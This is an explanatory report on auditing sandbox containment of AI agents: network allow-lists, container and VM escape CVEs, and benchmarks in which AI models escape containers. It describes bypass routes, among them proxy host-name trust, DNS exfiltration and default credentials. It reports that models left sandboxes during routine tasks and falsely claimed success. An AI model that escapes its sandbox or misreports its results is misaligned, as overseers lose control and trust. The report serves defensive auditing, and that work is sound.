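On the laptop, an administrator has to turn on a strict list, which blocks every address except the two listed, in every mode. Without it, Claude Code can ask the user to approve a new address, and in the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows unlisted addresses without asking. The administrator also has to turn off a feature that lets Claude retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and check that no commands are exempt from the sandbox. The agent has to run the test command, because a command typed by the developer usually runs outside the sandbox.

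If the third connection fails, the rule works for that shell command. But Claude Code's web-fetching tool does not follow the sandbox's list, and the agent also has to contact its model provider, which is a third destination. The claim is false for the agent as a whole, though it may be true for its shell commands. A company can put the agent's tools behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, but it would still have to add the model provider to the claim.

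The laptop's proxy also trusts the host name a program gives it and, by default, does not read encrypted traffic. In its May documentation, Anthropic warned that code could use this to reach hosts not on the list. Checking that the proxy refuses a connection to an unlisted host would not reveal this weakness.

On the Kubernetes cluster, a standard policy can specify an outside service only by its IP address, which may change. The administrator can instead let the agent contact only a proxy, which checks the two names. A policy that blocks all other traffic also blocks name lookups, so the administrator may have to allow them separately. These lookups can carry data out, as they did in AgentCore's Sandbox mode. The auditor should also check traffic to the machine that hosts the agent, because network policies cannot block it.

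Repeating the test without the policy matters because something else, such as a company firewall or a broken connection, could have blocked the third server. If the connection fails with the policy and succeeds without it, the policy is the likely reason. If it fails both times, the test does not show whether the plugin enforces the policy. The auditor should run both tests in a test area with no real data, on each type of machine in the cluster, and again immediately after starting a new container group.

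In the managed service, the customer can test the proxy but cannot examine it. The third server's log helps because an error message on the agent's side does not prove that nothing left the sandbox. Network access is off by default for Enterprise customers, so someone must have changed the setting to allow even two services. Anthropic's connectors, which link Claude to outside tools, make their calls from Anthropic's servers, so a test inside the sandbox does not cover them. The customer has to disable them or include them in the claim. Claude Code's separate cloud sessions also let customers allow or deny network access, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

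None of these tests shows what the registry or gateway can do with the traffic it receives. If either can contact other sites on the agent's behalf, the agent may have indirect access to them.

### Configuration benchmarks

A configuration benchmark is a published list of recommended settings. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes one for Kubernetes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publish a separate hardening guide, first released in August 2021 and updated to version 1.1 in March 2022 (Kubernetes, 2021). CIS supplies exact checks and settings, while the NSA and CISA guide explains the threats and why each recommendation matters (Rapid7, 2022). Those threats include insiders and the software supply chain.

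The CIS benchmark rightly calls for checking whether a cluster's network plugin supports network policies, but a scanner may not run that check. Tenable's *5.3.1 Ensure that the CNI in use supports Network Policies* states that its scanner, Nessus, "has not performed this check" and leaves it to the reader. Spectral's *Ensure that the CNI in use supports Network Policies* shows that the rule in another scanner, CloudGuard, only checks that the cluster has at least one network policy. A standard minikube cluster with one policy would pass, even though nothing enforces the policy.

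A benchmark result can show that particular settings matched the benchmark's list when the scanner ran. Scans are good at finding common mistakes across many machines. To use a result as evidence of containment, an auditor has to know what the scanner checked for each item and whether it skipped any.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives a customer evidence about the software on a machine that the customer cannot inspect. As the machine loads its software, its hardware records a cryptographic fingerprint of each part and signs the record. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, compares the fingerprints with those of an approved build. A key broker can withhold passwords and other secrets unless the fingerprints match.

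The comparison requires exact builds. For one type of installation with a key broker, NVIDIA lists virtual machine kernel 6.18.5 and Kata Containers 3.29, a runtime that puts containers inside virtual machines.

If the hardware and its signing keys are trustworthy, a valid attestation proves that the machine loaded the expected software, but not that the software is free of flaws or that its rules are right. An approved build that allowed three destinations would still pass. Attestation also covers only what the hardware measures. If it measures the agent's virtual machine but the network plugin runs on the host, the plugin could ignore the policy without affecting the attestation result.

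Customers cannot see the build or rules of the proxy used for a Cowork session. Attestation would give them evidence of both, but Anthropic's October overview does not mention it.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is a difference that develops between the configuration someone checked and the one now running, and ordinary use can cause it. When an operator approves a new address in OpenShell, OpenShell adds it to the sandbox's policy, where it stays until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. Claude Code can also save an approved address for future sessions. Someone can therefore add a third destination to a list of two without intending to change the containment claim.

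Software updates can change the protection even if the settings stay the same. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had turned it off. Since that version, the user's setting has taken precedence.

Cowork changed even more between June and October 2026. In June its agent loop ran on the user's device, and its activity did not appear in audit logs. In October new sessions ran in the cloud by default, and Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives administrators activity records, captured Cowork activity. An audit from June would describe the wrong system for most new sessions and understate the available records.

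NVIDIA recommends regularly destroying and rebuilding sandboxes, for example every week for virtual machines, and checking that they still isolate the agent. Rebuilding removes leftover files and approvals, but it also restores any mistake in the original template. An automated comparison with a saved configuration also misses mistakes in that configuration, because it only detects changes. An auditor should therefore compare the settings and also repeat the connection tests after updates.

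### Is misconfiguration the customer's responsibility?

When a missing plugin or an overly broad list lets an agent escape containment, a vendor may reply that configuration is the customer's job. Cloud companies call this arrangement shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it. Anthropic took this position on network access in its May documentation: "You are responsible for ensuring that only trusted domains are allowed."

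The reply is reasonable when the vendor has explained a setting that the customer can control and test. NVIDIA, for example, cannot choose the network plugin for a cluster it does not run, and in its guide it tells operators to use one that enforces policies and to check that it does. An operator who skips these steps has a weak complaint against NVIDIA.

It is less convincing when the vendor chose an unsafe default. Anthropic ships Claude Code with its sandbox off, and by default the tool runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start. OpenShell is safer because it refuses to start without the version of Landlock it needs, and Anthropic offers a similar refusal as an option. There are practical reasons for Anthropic's defaults, since many developers would be annoyed by a tool that refused to run. On Ubuntu 24.04, for example, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from working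 until an administrator adds an exception.

Customers also cannot always judge what they are allowing. Cowork leaked files through an approved address that no customer could have removed, and few would have known that the address accepted uploads to other people's accounts.

The reply is weakest for local Cowork sessions. Anthropic built the virtual machine and shipped it to users, but The Next Web reported that after the July finding, people who kept running Cowork locally remained exposed unless they hardened its configuration themselves. Anthropic had chosen a virtual machine because it did not expect Cowork's users to have the expertise to do that.

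The vendor's claim was too broad if it left out a plugin or setting that containment depends on, even when the customer is at fault. The vendor can also make it easier to check that the plugin or setting is in place. For example, Claude Code's documentation includes a few harmless commands that users can ask the agent to run to confirm that the sandbox is working.

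## The record of container and virtual machine escapes

An auditor can test whether a network policy blocks a connection today, but cannot test for a kernel flaw that nobody has found yet. The public record of past flaws gives some idea of how often they are found and how long they take to fix. This evidence is observational, because nobody chose the products systematically or controlled how hard researchers looked.

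### What a CVE entry contains

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international catalogue of publicly disclosed security flaws, each with its own number. Software makers and other approved organizations assign the numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies the entries and adds its own analysis.

Amazon published a vulnerability entry for Firecracker, its microVM monitor, on 7 April 2026. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker with administrator rights inside a microVM could crash the monitor or possibly run code on the host. The fault affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0. NVD's copy, *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), lists 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 as the fixed versions and notes that running code on the host requires further conditions. An auditor can check a vendor's list of builds against these version numbers in a few minutes.

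The entry does not show how hard anyone had searched Firecracker for faults before, or how many customers have installed the fix. Severity scores also depend on who calculates them. Aleksa Sarai, a maintainer of the container runtime runc, scored three escapes at 7.3 out of 10 in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), but warned that anyone assessing the same faults in Docker or Kubernetes would probably score them much higher.

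Some containment failures never enter the CVE record, because someone first has to decide that they count as vulnerabilities. Sarai reports that LXC, another container system, appeared to have bugs similar to runc's. LXC's policy is that a container is fundamentally insecure unless its administrator account is separate from the host's, so its developers do not treat escapes from containers without that separation as security issues. The threat model for containerd, which manages containers on many Kubernetes machines, excludes attacks through third-party plugins. The use of name lookups to carry data out of AgentCore's Sandbox mode had no CVE number when BeyondTrust published it.

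### Container runtimes and NVIDIA's toolkit

The faults below let a malicious container reach the host machine. Many AI workloads depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. The security company Wiz found both of the toolkit faults listed.

| Fault | Boundary affected | Versions | Time to a fix | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | runc | Up to 1.0-rc6 | Patch came out with the disclosure, 11 February 2019 | Host operators |
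| CVE-2024-21626 | runc | 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 | Version 1.1.12 came out with the disclosure, 31 January 2024 | Host operators |
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Up to 1.16.1 | 25 days from Wiz's report to the first fix, then over four months to a fuller one | Operators of GPU hosts |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Up to 1.17.7 | 59 days from Wiz's report | Operators of GPU hosts |
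| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 | runc | All known versions for two faults, 1.0.0-rc3 onwards for CVE-2025-52565 | Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 came out on 5 November 2025, 20 days after a private notice to vendors | Linux distributors, then host operators |

Researchers usually tell the maintainers about a fault in private and wait before disclosing it publicly. So even when a fix comes out on the day of disclosure, some people have typically known about the fault for weeks while customers have not.

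NVIDIA's first fix for CVE-2024-0132, released in version 1.16.2 in September 2024, was incomplete, and an attacker could still bypass it. NVIDIA closed that gap in version 1.17.4 in February 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359. A customer who installed the first fix promptly and considered the flaw fixed was still exposed until the second fix.

The same thing happened with runc over a much longer period. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces CVE-2025-52881 to an incomplete fix for a fault catalogued in 2019. The developers knew this kind of attack was possible. According to Sarai, they had discussed it at conferences and were working on a more thorough fix when other people reported the problem. For years, the catalogue listed the old fault as fixed while the developers knew that a related weakness remained.

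All three 2025 runc faults require some influence over how a container starts, for example through its image or build file. An agent inside a container that someone else had configured could not have used them directly, but an agent with permission to build and start its own containers might have. Two customers with the same vulnerable version of runc could therefore face quite different risks.

Most customers get runc through a Linux distributor, which adds another delay. Ubuntu published its update on 4 November 2025. Red Hat's *RHSA-2025:19927* (2025) followed on 8 November and AlmaLinux's *ALSA-2025:20957* (2025) on 19 November. Ubuntu's update caused regressions, which *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected on 24 November. Operators therefore have good reason to test an update before installing it everywhere, and a realistic patching deadline has to leave time for that.

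Updating the runtime does not fix flaws in the software around it. NanoVMs, a company that sells an alternative to containers, counted 16 container escapes from the start of 2025 to early February 2026. Eight were in runtimes, and the other eight were in surrounding software such as orchestrators, which start and manage containers across many machines. NanoVMs has an interest in a high count and does not call its list authoritative, but the even split suggests that anyone who tracks only runc will miss many escapes.

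### Faults in the shared kernel

In 2026 researchers disclosed several faults in the Linux kernel that could let code in an ordinary container reach the rest of the host.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel fault, let code in one container affect others on the same host. *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) Patches Released* (Wright, 2026) reported that AlmaLinux, a free distribution modelled on Red Hat's, began releasing patched kernels to all users on 1 May. E2B, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, said that the fault did not affect its customers because each sandbox runs in a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel. E2B was advertising its product, but its argument is sound for this fault.

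GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), from July, let an ordinary user become administrator of the machine, even from inside a container, according to AlmaLinux (2026). SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564), from August, also allowed container escapes. Antipov (2026) writes in *18 лет в ядре Linux* that it had been in the kernel since version 2.6.25, released 18 years earlier. Even though Linux is among the most closely examined software in the world, 18 years without a report of this flaw was poor evidence that it did not exist.

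The kernel's developers fixed CVE-2026-80521, another container escape, on 6 August. On 22 September the security firm DepthFirst published a working exploit for Ubuntu 26.04. Ubuntu still listed that release as vulnerable a day later, 48 days after the original fix (Whittaker, 2026, *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*). Nobody had confirmed any real attacks, but a customer who had installed every Ubuntu update on time was still exposed to the exploit.

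Ubuntu and Red Hat also lacked fixes in October for a flaw in the kernel's network code, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Anthropic said it had exploited that flaw to run commands as an administrator on certain servers.

A fault can also become dangerous before it has a CVE number. In June, working exploit code was public for a kernel fault that gave control of the host, but the fault did not yet have a CVE number or a Red Hat fix. AlmaLinux decided to adapt a fix from the main Linux project and ship it ahead of Red Hat. A scanner that matches software against CVE numbers would have missed the fault.

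Kernel fixes need revision too. In May, AlmaLinux rebuilt its first test kernels for the Fragnesia fault (CVE-2026-46300) to include follow-up fixes. Someone who had tested the first build and written "patched" in an audit file would have needed to check which build they had tested.

A kernel's version number may not show whether it has been fixed, because distributors copy fixes into older kernels and keep the old number. *Januscape and Bad Epoll* (Lukoshko, 2026) lists fixed builds of kernels 4.18, 5.14 and 6.12 for the same two faults. "Linux 5.14" could therefore mean a fixed kernel or a vulnerable one, so an auditor needs the distributor's full build number. The auditor also needs to know which kernel is running, because a machine can keep using the old kernel after a new one is installed, until someone restarts it.

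### gVisor, Firecracker and the hypervisors

gVisor had only a handful of CVE entries by the end of 2025. One of them, CVE-2018-16359, concerned a filter around gVisor's substitute kernel that permitted a call for renaming files on the host. The developers fixed it in August 2018, and operators had to update.

Firecracker's record is also short. CVE-2019-18960 was a memory error in versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 that an attacker inside a microVM might have been able to exploit. The April 2026 fault affected a wider range of versions.

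Larger and older hypervisors have longer records. VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), disclosed in May 2015, was a fault in QEMU's virtual floppy drive that had existed for about eleven years. In 2021 Felix Wilhelm of Google published a breakout through KVM, which Firecracker relies on. It affected machines with AMD processors running Linux 5.10 or later until the flaw was fixed that spring. In July 2026, AlmaLinux's kernel update *ALSA-2026:36956* (2026) corrected another memory fault in KVM. Escapes have also happened outside research. When Broadcom fixed three faults in VMware's hypervisors in March 2025, it said it had information that attackers were already using them.

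PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), disclosed in October 2026, is the escape most relevant to AI agents. Vercel, a cloud company that runs code for agents in Firecracker microVMs, had described the microVM as "isolated from the host and from every other workload on the same machine". Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai showed on Vercel's live service that code inside a microVM could read host memory. On test machines set up like Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and gained administrator control of it. Vercel said no report showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

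The fault was in the host kernel's networking code, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Giving each sandbox its own kernel, which protected E2B from Copy Fail, does not protect against this kind of fault, because the host's kernel still handles the sandbox's network traffic. Customers could not fix it themselves, because host operators had to install a new kernel. The developer who wrote the kernel change called it "a defence in depth measure" and noted that a fuller check was still missing.

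PwnEscape also shows how hard it is to count escapes by component. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported that Vercel's chief executive confirmed on 3 October that the fault was in KVM. Anyone counting that week would have attributed the escape to the wrong component. A search of Firecracker's own CVE entries would miss PwnEscape, even though code had escaped from a Firecracker microVM. An auditor therefore has to check the record of everything in the trusted computing base, including the host's kernel.

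### What a vendor can still claim

No vendor can credibly say that a container sharing its host's kernel is impossible to escape. People have escaped such containers through flaws in the runtime, in added components such as NVIDIA's container toolkit, and in the kernel. Replacing a faulty component removes that flaw, but other components may have flaws too.

*A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest catalogue of these weaknesses. It analyses more than 200 and, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025), sorts them into 47 categories across 11 attack vectors. Not all of them allow an escape, because the survey covers the applications inside containers as well as hardware, the kernel, the runtime and orchestration. A flaw in an application may let an attacker into a container without helping them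 escape it. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) used only the kernel, runtime and orchestration layers of this scheme when they built escape tests for AI models in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*.

Official advice is consistent with this history. Microsoft states in its documentation for Windows containers, which raesene (2022) quotes, that "Only hypervisor-isolated containers provide a security boundary". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its cloud guidance, also trusts hardware-backed virtualization more than containers alone to keep customers apart. Neither position rules out containers. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) allows them and sets minimum security measures. Netflix, as Aqua Security quotes it, acknowledged the risks and chose to use containers "as part of our security boundary". That choice is defensible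 when there are other layers of security beyond the container, or when an escape would expose little of value.

A vendor can make a narrower claim that history does not contradict. It should name exact builds, as the five-part form requires, and it should also say how quickly the operator will respond to a new fault. For the sales agent in the first section, the vendor could add this sentence:

> If anyone discloses a fault that could let the agent escape, the operator will install a fix or stop the agent within seven days of the disclosure or the first public fix, whichever comes first.

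The deadline's starting point matters more than its length. If the seven days began when Ubuntu released its update, an operator could have kept running agents on a kernel vulnerable to CVE-2026-80521 after the exploit was public and still met the deadline. The option to stop the agent is also necessary, because sometimes there is no fix to install. Seven days may be too long for an agent that runs strangers' code next to other customers' data, and stricter than necessary for one on an isolated test machine.

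An auditor can check such a promise against past faults. For each fault, the operator should be able to show when it learned of the fault, when it updated or stopped the affected machines, and which build they ran afterwards. These records are better evidence than a written patching policy because they include the delays that distributors and testing cause.

### Why counts do not rank products

CVE counts are an unreliable way to compare products because they partly reflect how each project keeps its records. In February 2024 the Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own CVE numbers, and they assign one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. NanoVMs later noted about 615 kernel entries in part of one year. A change in numbering policy can produce such a jump even if the code is no worse. In addition, many of those bugs are in drivers or features that a container cannot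 reach.

Popularity also distorts the count. runc runs on a huge number of servers, so researchers get attention for finding an escape from it, and attackers would gain far more from one than from an escape from an obscure sandbox. Prize money can also raise the count without the products having become less secure. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that researchers at that hacking contest showed 47 previously unknown faults in three days in May 2026.

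gVisor's short record may mean that its code is better, that fewer people have searched it, or both. There are independent reasons to expect fewer faults of some kinds. gVisor's memory-safe language prevents many common memory errors, and Firecracker has far less code than QEMU. An auditor can examine those properties directly. It is harder to learn anything from an empty record for a new agent gateway. Its developers may have written excellent software, or perhaps no outsider has ever looked at it. They may also have fixed faults without publishing them.

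Comparisons within one project are somewhat more reliable. If a vendor has fixed three faults in the same component and each fix left a gap, an auditor has grounds to question how the vendor checks its fixes. The details of the faults matter more here than the number of faults.

### Clean records and AI-assisted discovery

In 2026 AI models began to change how people find these faults. Yibelo's team found PwnEscape using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, while people directed the work and checked promising results on their own machines. Snoke (2026) credits Jeremy Brown with using AI to find a fault in a sandbox made by the AI company Cohere. Snoke wrote the notice for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers report faults to vendors. According to the notice, Cohere heard about the fault on 19 February 2026, and its statement is dated 22 April.

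Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, reports that Firecracker had survived a test similar to Vercel's only a month before PwnEscape. That result was evidence, but its strength depended on how likely the test was to find a fault of this kind.

Finding no escape is stronger evidence that a sandbox is secure if the search would probably have found one. Suppose an auditor initially believes there is a 50% chance that a sandbox contains a discoverable escape. If a search would find such an escape 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the auditor's estimate only to about 44%. If the search would find it 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 9%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for an actual product.

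Better tools for finding faults make old clean records weaker evidence of security. Ten years without a reported fault may only mean that finding one took months of expert work, which few people were willing to put in for that product. An attacker with a current model can now search code that nobody had thought worth the effort. A new clean result can be more convincing if capable models have searched the current version thoroughly. The same tools also help developers find and fix faults before release, and a burst of new CVE entries may mean that a product is improving.

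The time available for patching is probably also shrinking. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the fault was, and Marchand and colleagues found that models could exploit some known container faults. A patching deadline that was reasonable when an expert needed several weeks to write an exploit may now be too long.

A vendor that cites a clean record should say who searched for faults, which models they used, how long they searched, which version and components they covered, and what they found. A vendor that reports a month of searching with a current model, and lists the faults it fixed as a result, gives a buyer better evidence than one whose product has no CVE entries.

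## Controlled tests of whether AI models can leave a container

A short vulnerability record may only mean that few people looked for vulnerabilities. In a controlled test, testers choose the weakness, the attacker and the length of the attempt, so they can measure how often a particular AI model escapes when a way out exists.

The main public test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released it in March 2026 and later updated their results.

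### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues wrote 18 tasks that each put a model inside a container with a known weakness. Four tasks involve orchestration software, eight involve the container runtime and its settings, and six involve the host's kernel. Some weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container too many privileges. Others are old software faults, including two of the runc faults from the previous section.

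The model gets a command line and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. The researchers tell it that it is in a container and must obtain the contents of a file on the host, but not which weakness is present. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still isolated from the researchers' computers. For each task, the researchers ran a working solution to confirm that a way out existed.

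A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of the file. Models' own reports would have been unreliable, since DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs.

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based mainly on how long a specialist would need. Level 1 tasks take under ten minutes and level 5 tasks take one to two hours. The levels are a rough guide, because two more experts who rated the tasks independently matched the first on 11 and 10 of the 18, though they never differed by more than two levels.

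### What the models achieved

Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 90 runs. The first set of models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their runs. At level 3, each succeeded in 40% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 56%. Neither succeeded at level 4 or 5.

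The totals for Opus 4.5 imply that it escaped in all 30 runs on the six easiest tasks. Those tasks involve the kind of configuration mistakes that Marchand and colleagues expect in developer tools and hastily built agent prototypes. An operator can fix such mistakes without buying a different sandbox.

Within two months the researchers had tested several newer models, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The last column for these models comes from the number of failed runs.

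| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

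Mythos Preview escaped in all but 14 runs, and in those the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the attempt and attract attention. That is sensible for measuring escapes, but an auditor may have to count crashes differently. In 18 of the newer models' runs, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. On a shared server, a similar crash could cut off the other customers, which would refute a claim that one customer's agent cannot disrupt another's work.

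### Share of runs and "solved at least once"

Across 90 runs, Mythos Preview escaped 84% of the time and solved every task at least once. A model with a 20% chance of success per run has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, so an "at least once" figure means little without the number of attempts.

The paper seems to mix the two measures. It says Opus 4.5 "succeeded on 56% of samples" and compares this with Mythos Preview's 100%, but elsewhere it gives Opus 4.5's share of successful runs as 49%. The 56% would make sense if Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once. In that case, the improvement was from 49% to 84% of runs, or from 56% to 100% of tasks.

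The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate was 59%, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

One success refutes a claim that containment cannot be bypassed, so the "at least once" figure matters more for testing that claim. The share of runs helps to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. OpenAI uses the stricter count when it tests its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes a test of n attempts only if it withstands all n.

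### Token budgets and persistence

Across all the tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many of the original runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford a lot of attempts.

Individual tasks did not all follow this trend. On some, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the model had to do a minimum amount of work before it could escape. Even hundreds of runs with a smaller token budget would probably produce no escapes on these tasks. On other tasks, the successful runs varied widely in length, so many short attempts might work better than a few long ones. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a given budget does not rule out a weakness.

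On the harder tasks, the newer models' success rates levelled off as the budget grew. This is weak evidence of a limit to their ability, because crashed sandboxes caused much of the levelling.

The attacker's knowledge also affects the result. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled. GPT-5 benefited at small budgets but not much at larger ones. A vendor that tests its sandbox with an uninformed model may therefore underestimate an attacker who has read the latest vulnerability notices. The models in SandboxEscapeBench also had no web search or long-term memory, and the researchers say better tools might improve the scores.

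GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they could not check this. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its full budget in 92% of its failed runs, and it produced wording that resembled a refusal in nearly half of all its runs. Its low score may therefore reflect its willingness to try as much as its ability. A vendor could make its sandbox look secure by testing it with a model that gives up early, so an auditor should ask for the transcripts as well as the score.

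### Four routes the testers had not planned

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models escaped in four unintended ways. Two relied on default login credentials that came with the virtual machine software. The researchers fixed these by turning off password logins and replacing the default keys. In the other two, models used a different fault from the one the task was meant to test, and the researchers removed the feature or privilege that made it possible.

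The credentials let a model go around the container without breaking it. Such a run was scored the same as an intended escape, and the researchers noticed the difference only by analysing transcripts. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents one of these cases as evidence that gaps appear even in setups designed by security-conscious teams. The team knew which weaknesses it had planted and still left other routes open. A vendor that says it has closed every route needs to explain how it found them all.

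### When a benchmark becomes too easy

Mythos Preview solved every task in the public version of SandboxEscapeBench only weeks after its release, so that version cannot show whether a later model is better. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own use.

Another weakness of public tasks is that a model may have seen the answers during training, since every fault in SandboxEscapeBench has a published exploit. In one of the unplanned escapes, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered that a default login key was public and where to download it. Remembering published exploits is useful to attackers, but it does not show whether a model can find a new fault in a fully updated sandbox.

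OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known faults into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned the faults in training, so it built a private version with 20 serious faults in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. These faults had all become public between June and August 2026, which made it less likely that the model had already learned them. During that test, Astra also found and used two faults that nobody had reported before.

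In its FrontierCyber test, Irregular gives models current software and devices with no planted faults and does not tell them where to look. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

In OpenAI's own assessment, by contrast, human experts led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. The two tests used different targets and different amounts of human help, so both results can be right, but they show that whether a model is found to be capable of something depends heavily on who ran the test and how. Neither test measured container escapes. However, Astra is much newer than the models in the SandboxEscapeBench paper, and both results suggest that the paper's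 scores understate what current models can do.

### What zero escapes would show

Suppose a vendor runs a model against its sandbox n times and sees no escape. If every run is independent and has the same chance p of an escape, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

> Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A higher escape rate would have produced at least one escape more than 95% of the time.

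| Runs with no escape | 95% upper bound on the escape rate per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SandboxEscapeBench runs each task five times. Five runs without an escape are consistent with a model that would escape almost half the time. Even 300 such runs are consistent with an escape rate of 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one escape.

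More generally, a clean test of n runs cannot exclude an escape rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of success in another n attempts. A vendor therefore has to run far more tests than the attempts it expects from attackers. To show with 95% confidence that 300 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing an escape, it would need about 17,500 clean runs. That is affordable at $1 per run, but a run with a budget of 100 million tokens costs much more.

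### Why the real risk may be higher

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one model with the same instructions may be nearly independent if each starts in a fresh sandbox and no information passes between them. But real attackers share information. An agent with long-term memory can continue from where its last attempt stopped, and once one agent finds a way out, others can copy it, which could raise the escape rate from 1% to nearly 100%.

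Independence also fails when a tester combines runs from different situations. GPT-5 made 25 runs on the five hardest tasks without escaping, which gives an upper bound of 11% on the chance of escape if that chance was the same in every run. But each task had only five runs, so the bound for any one task is 45%.

Assuming that the attacker stays the same is even less realistic. Mythos Preview solved all five of those tasks at least once. It failed in only 14 of its 90 runs, so it must have escaped in at least 11 of its 25 runs on the hardest tasks, or 44%. The 11% bound was valid for GPT-5 with 2.5 million tokens per run, but it was not a property of the containers, which had the same planted weaknesses when the stronger model was tested.

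A test that finds no escape should therefore be reported with the model, token budget, instructions and tools used, and the result should be treated as out of date once a much stronger model becomes available. OpenAI added a similar warning about its alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

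### From models to products

SandboxEscapeBench measures what models can do when a container has a weakness, not how often the containers that companies use have one. Marchand and colleagues planted every weakness, and nobody was watching for attacks or trying to stop them. The researchers say their results should not be read as the likelihood of a full compromise in a defended system. A vendor whose containers have none of the 18 weaknesses can reasonably say the scores do not apply to its product, but it would still have to show that no other weakness exists.

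The test also tells the model to escape. Anthropic's Siren test instead gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Measures such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model reduced this by up to 96%. That matters for everyday risk, but it does not show that a sandbox can hold a model that tries to leave.

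Some vendors have nevertheless used the benchmark to promote their products. One is Edera, which sells a runtime that puts each workload in its own small virtual machine. Edera announces "Zero Escapes on Edera" in its *Container Escape Benchmark*. It tried 14 of the 18 scenarios on a live system and assessed the other four from its product's design. One scenario exposed the host's files because the operator had shared them with the workload. Edera openly excludes that case as a configuration mistake.

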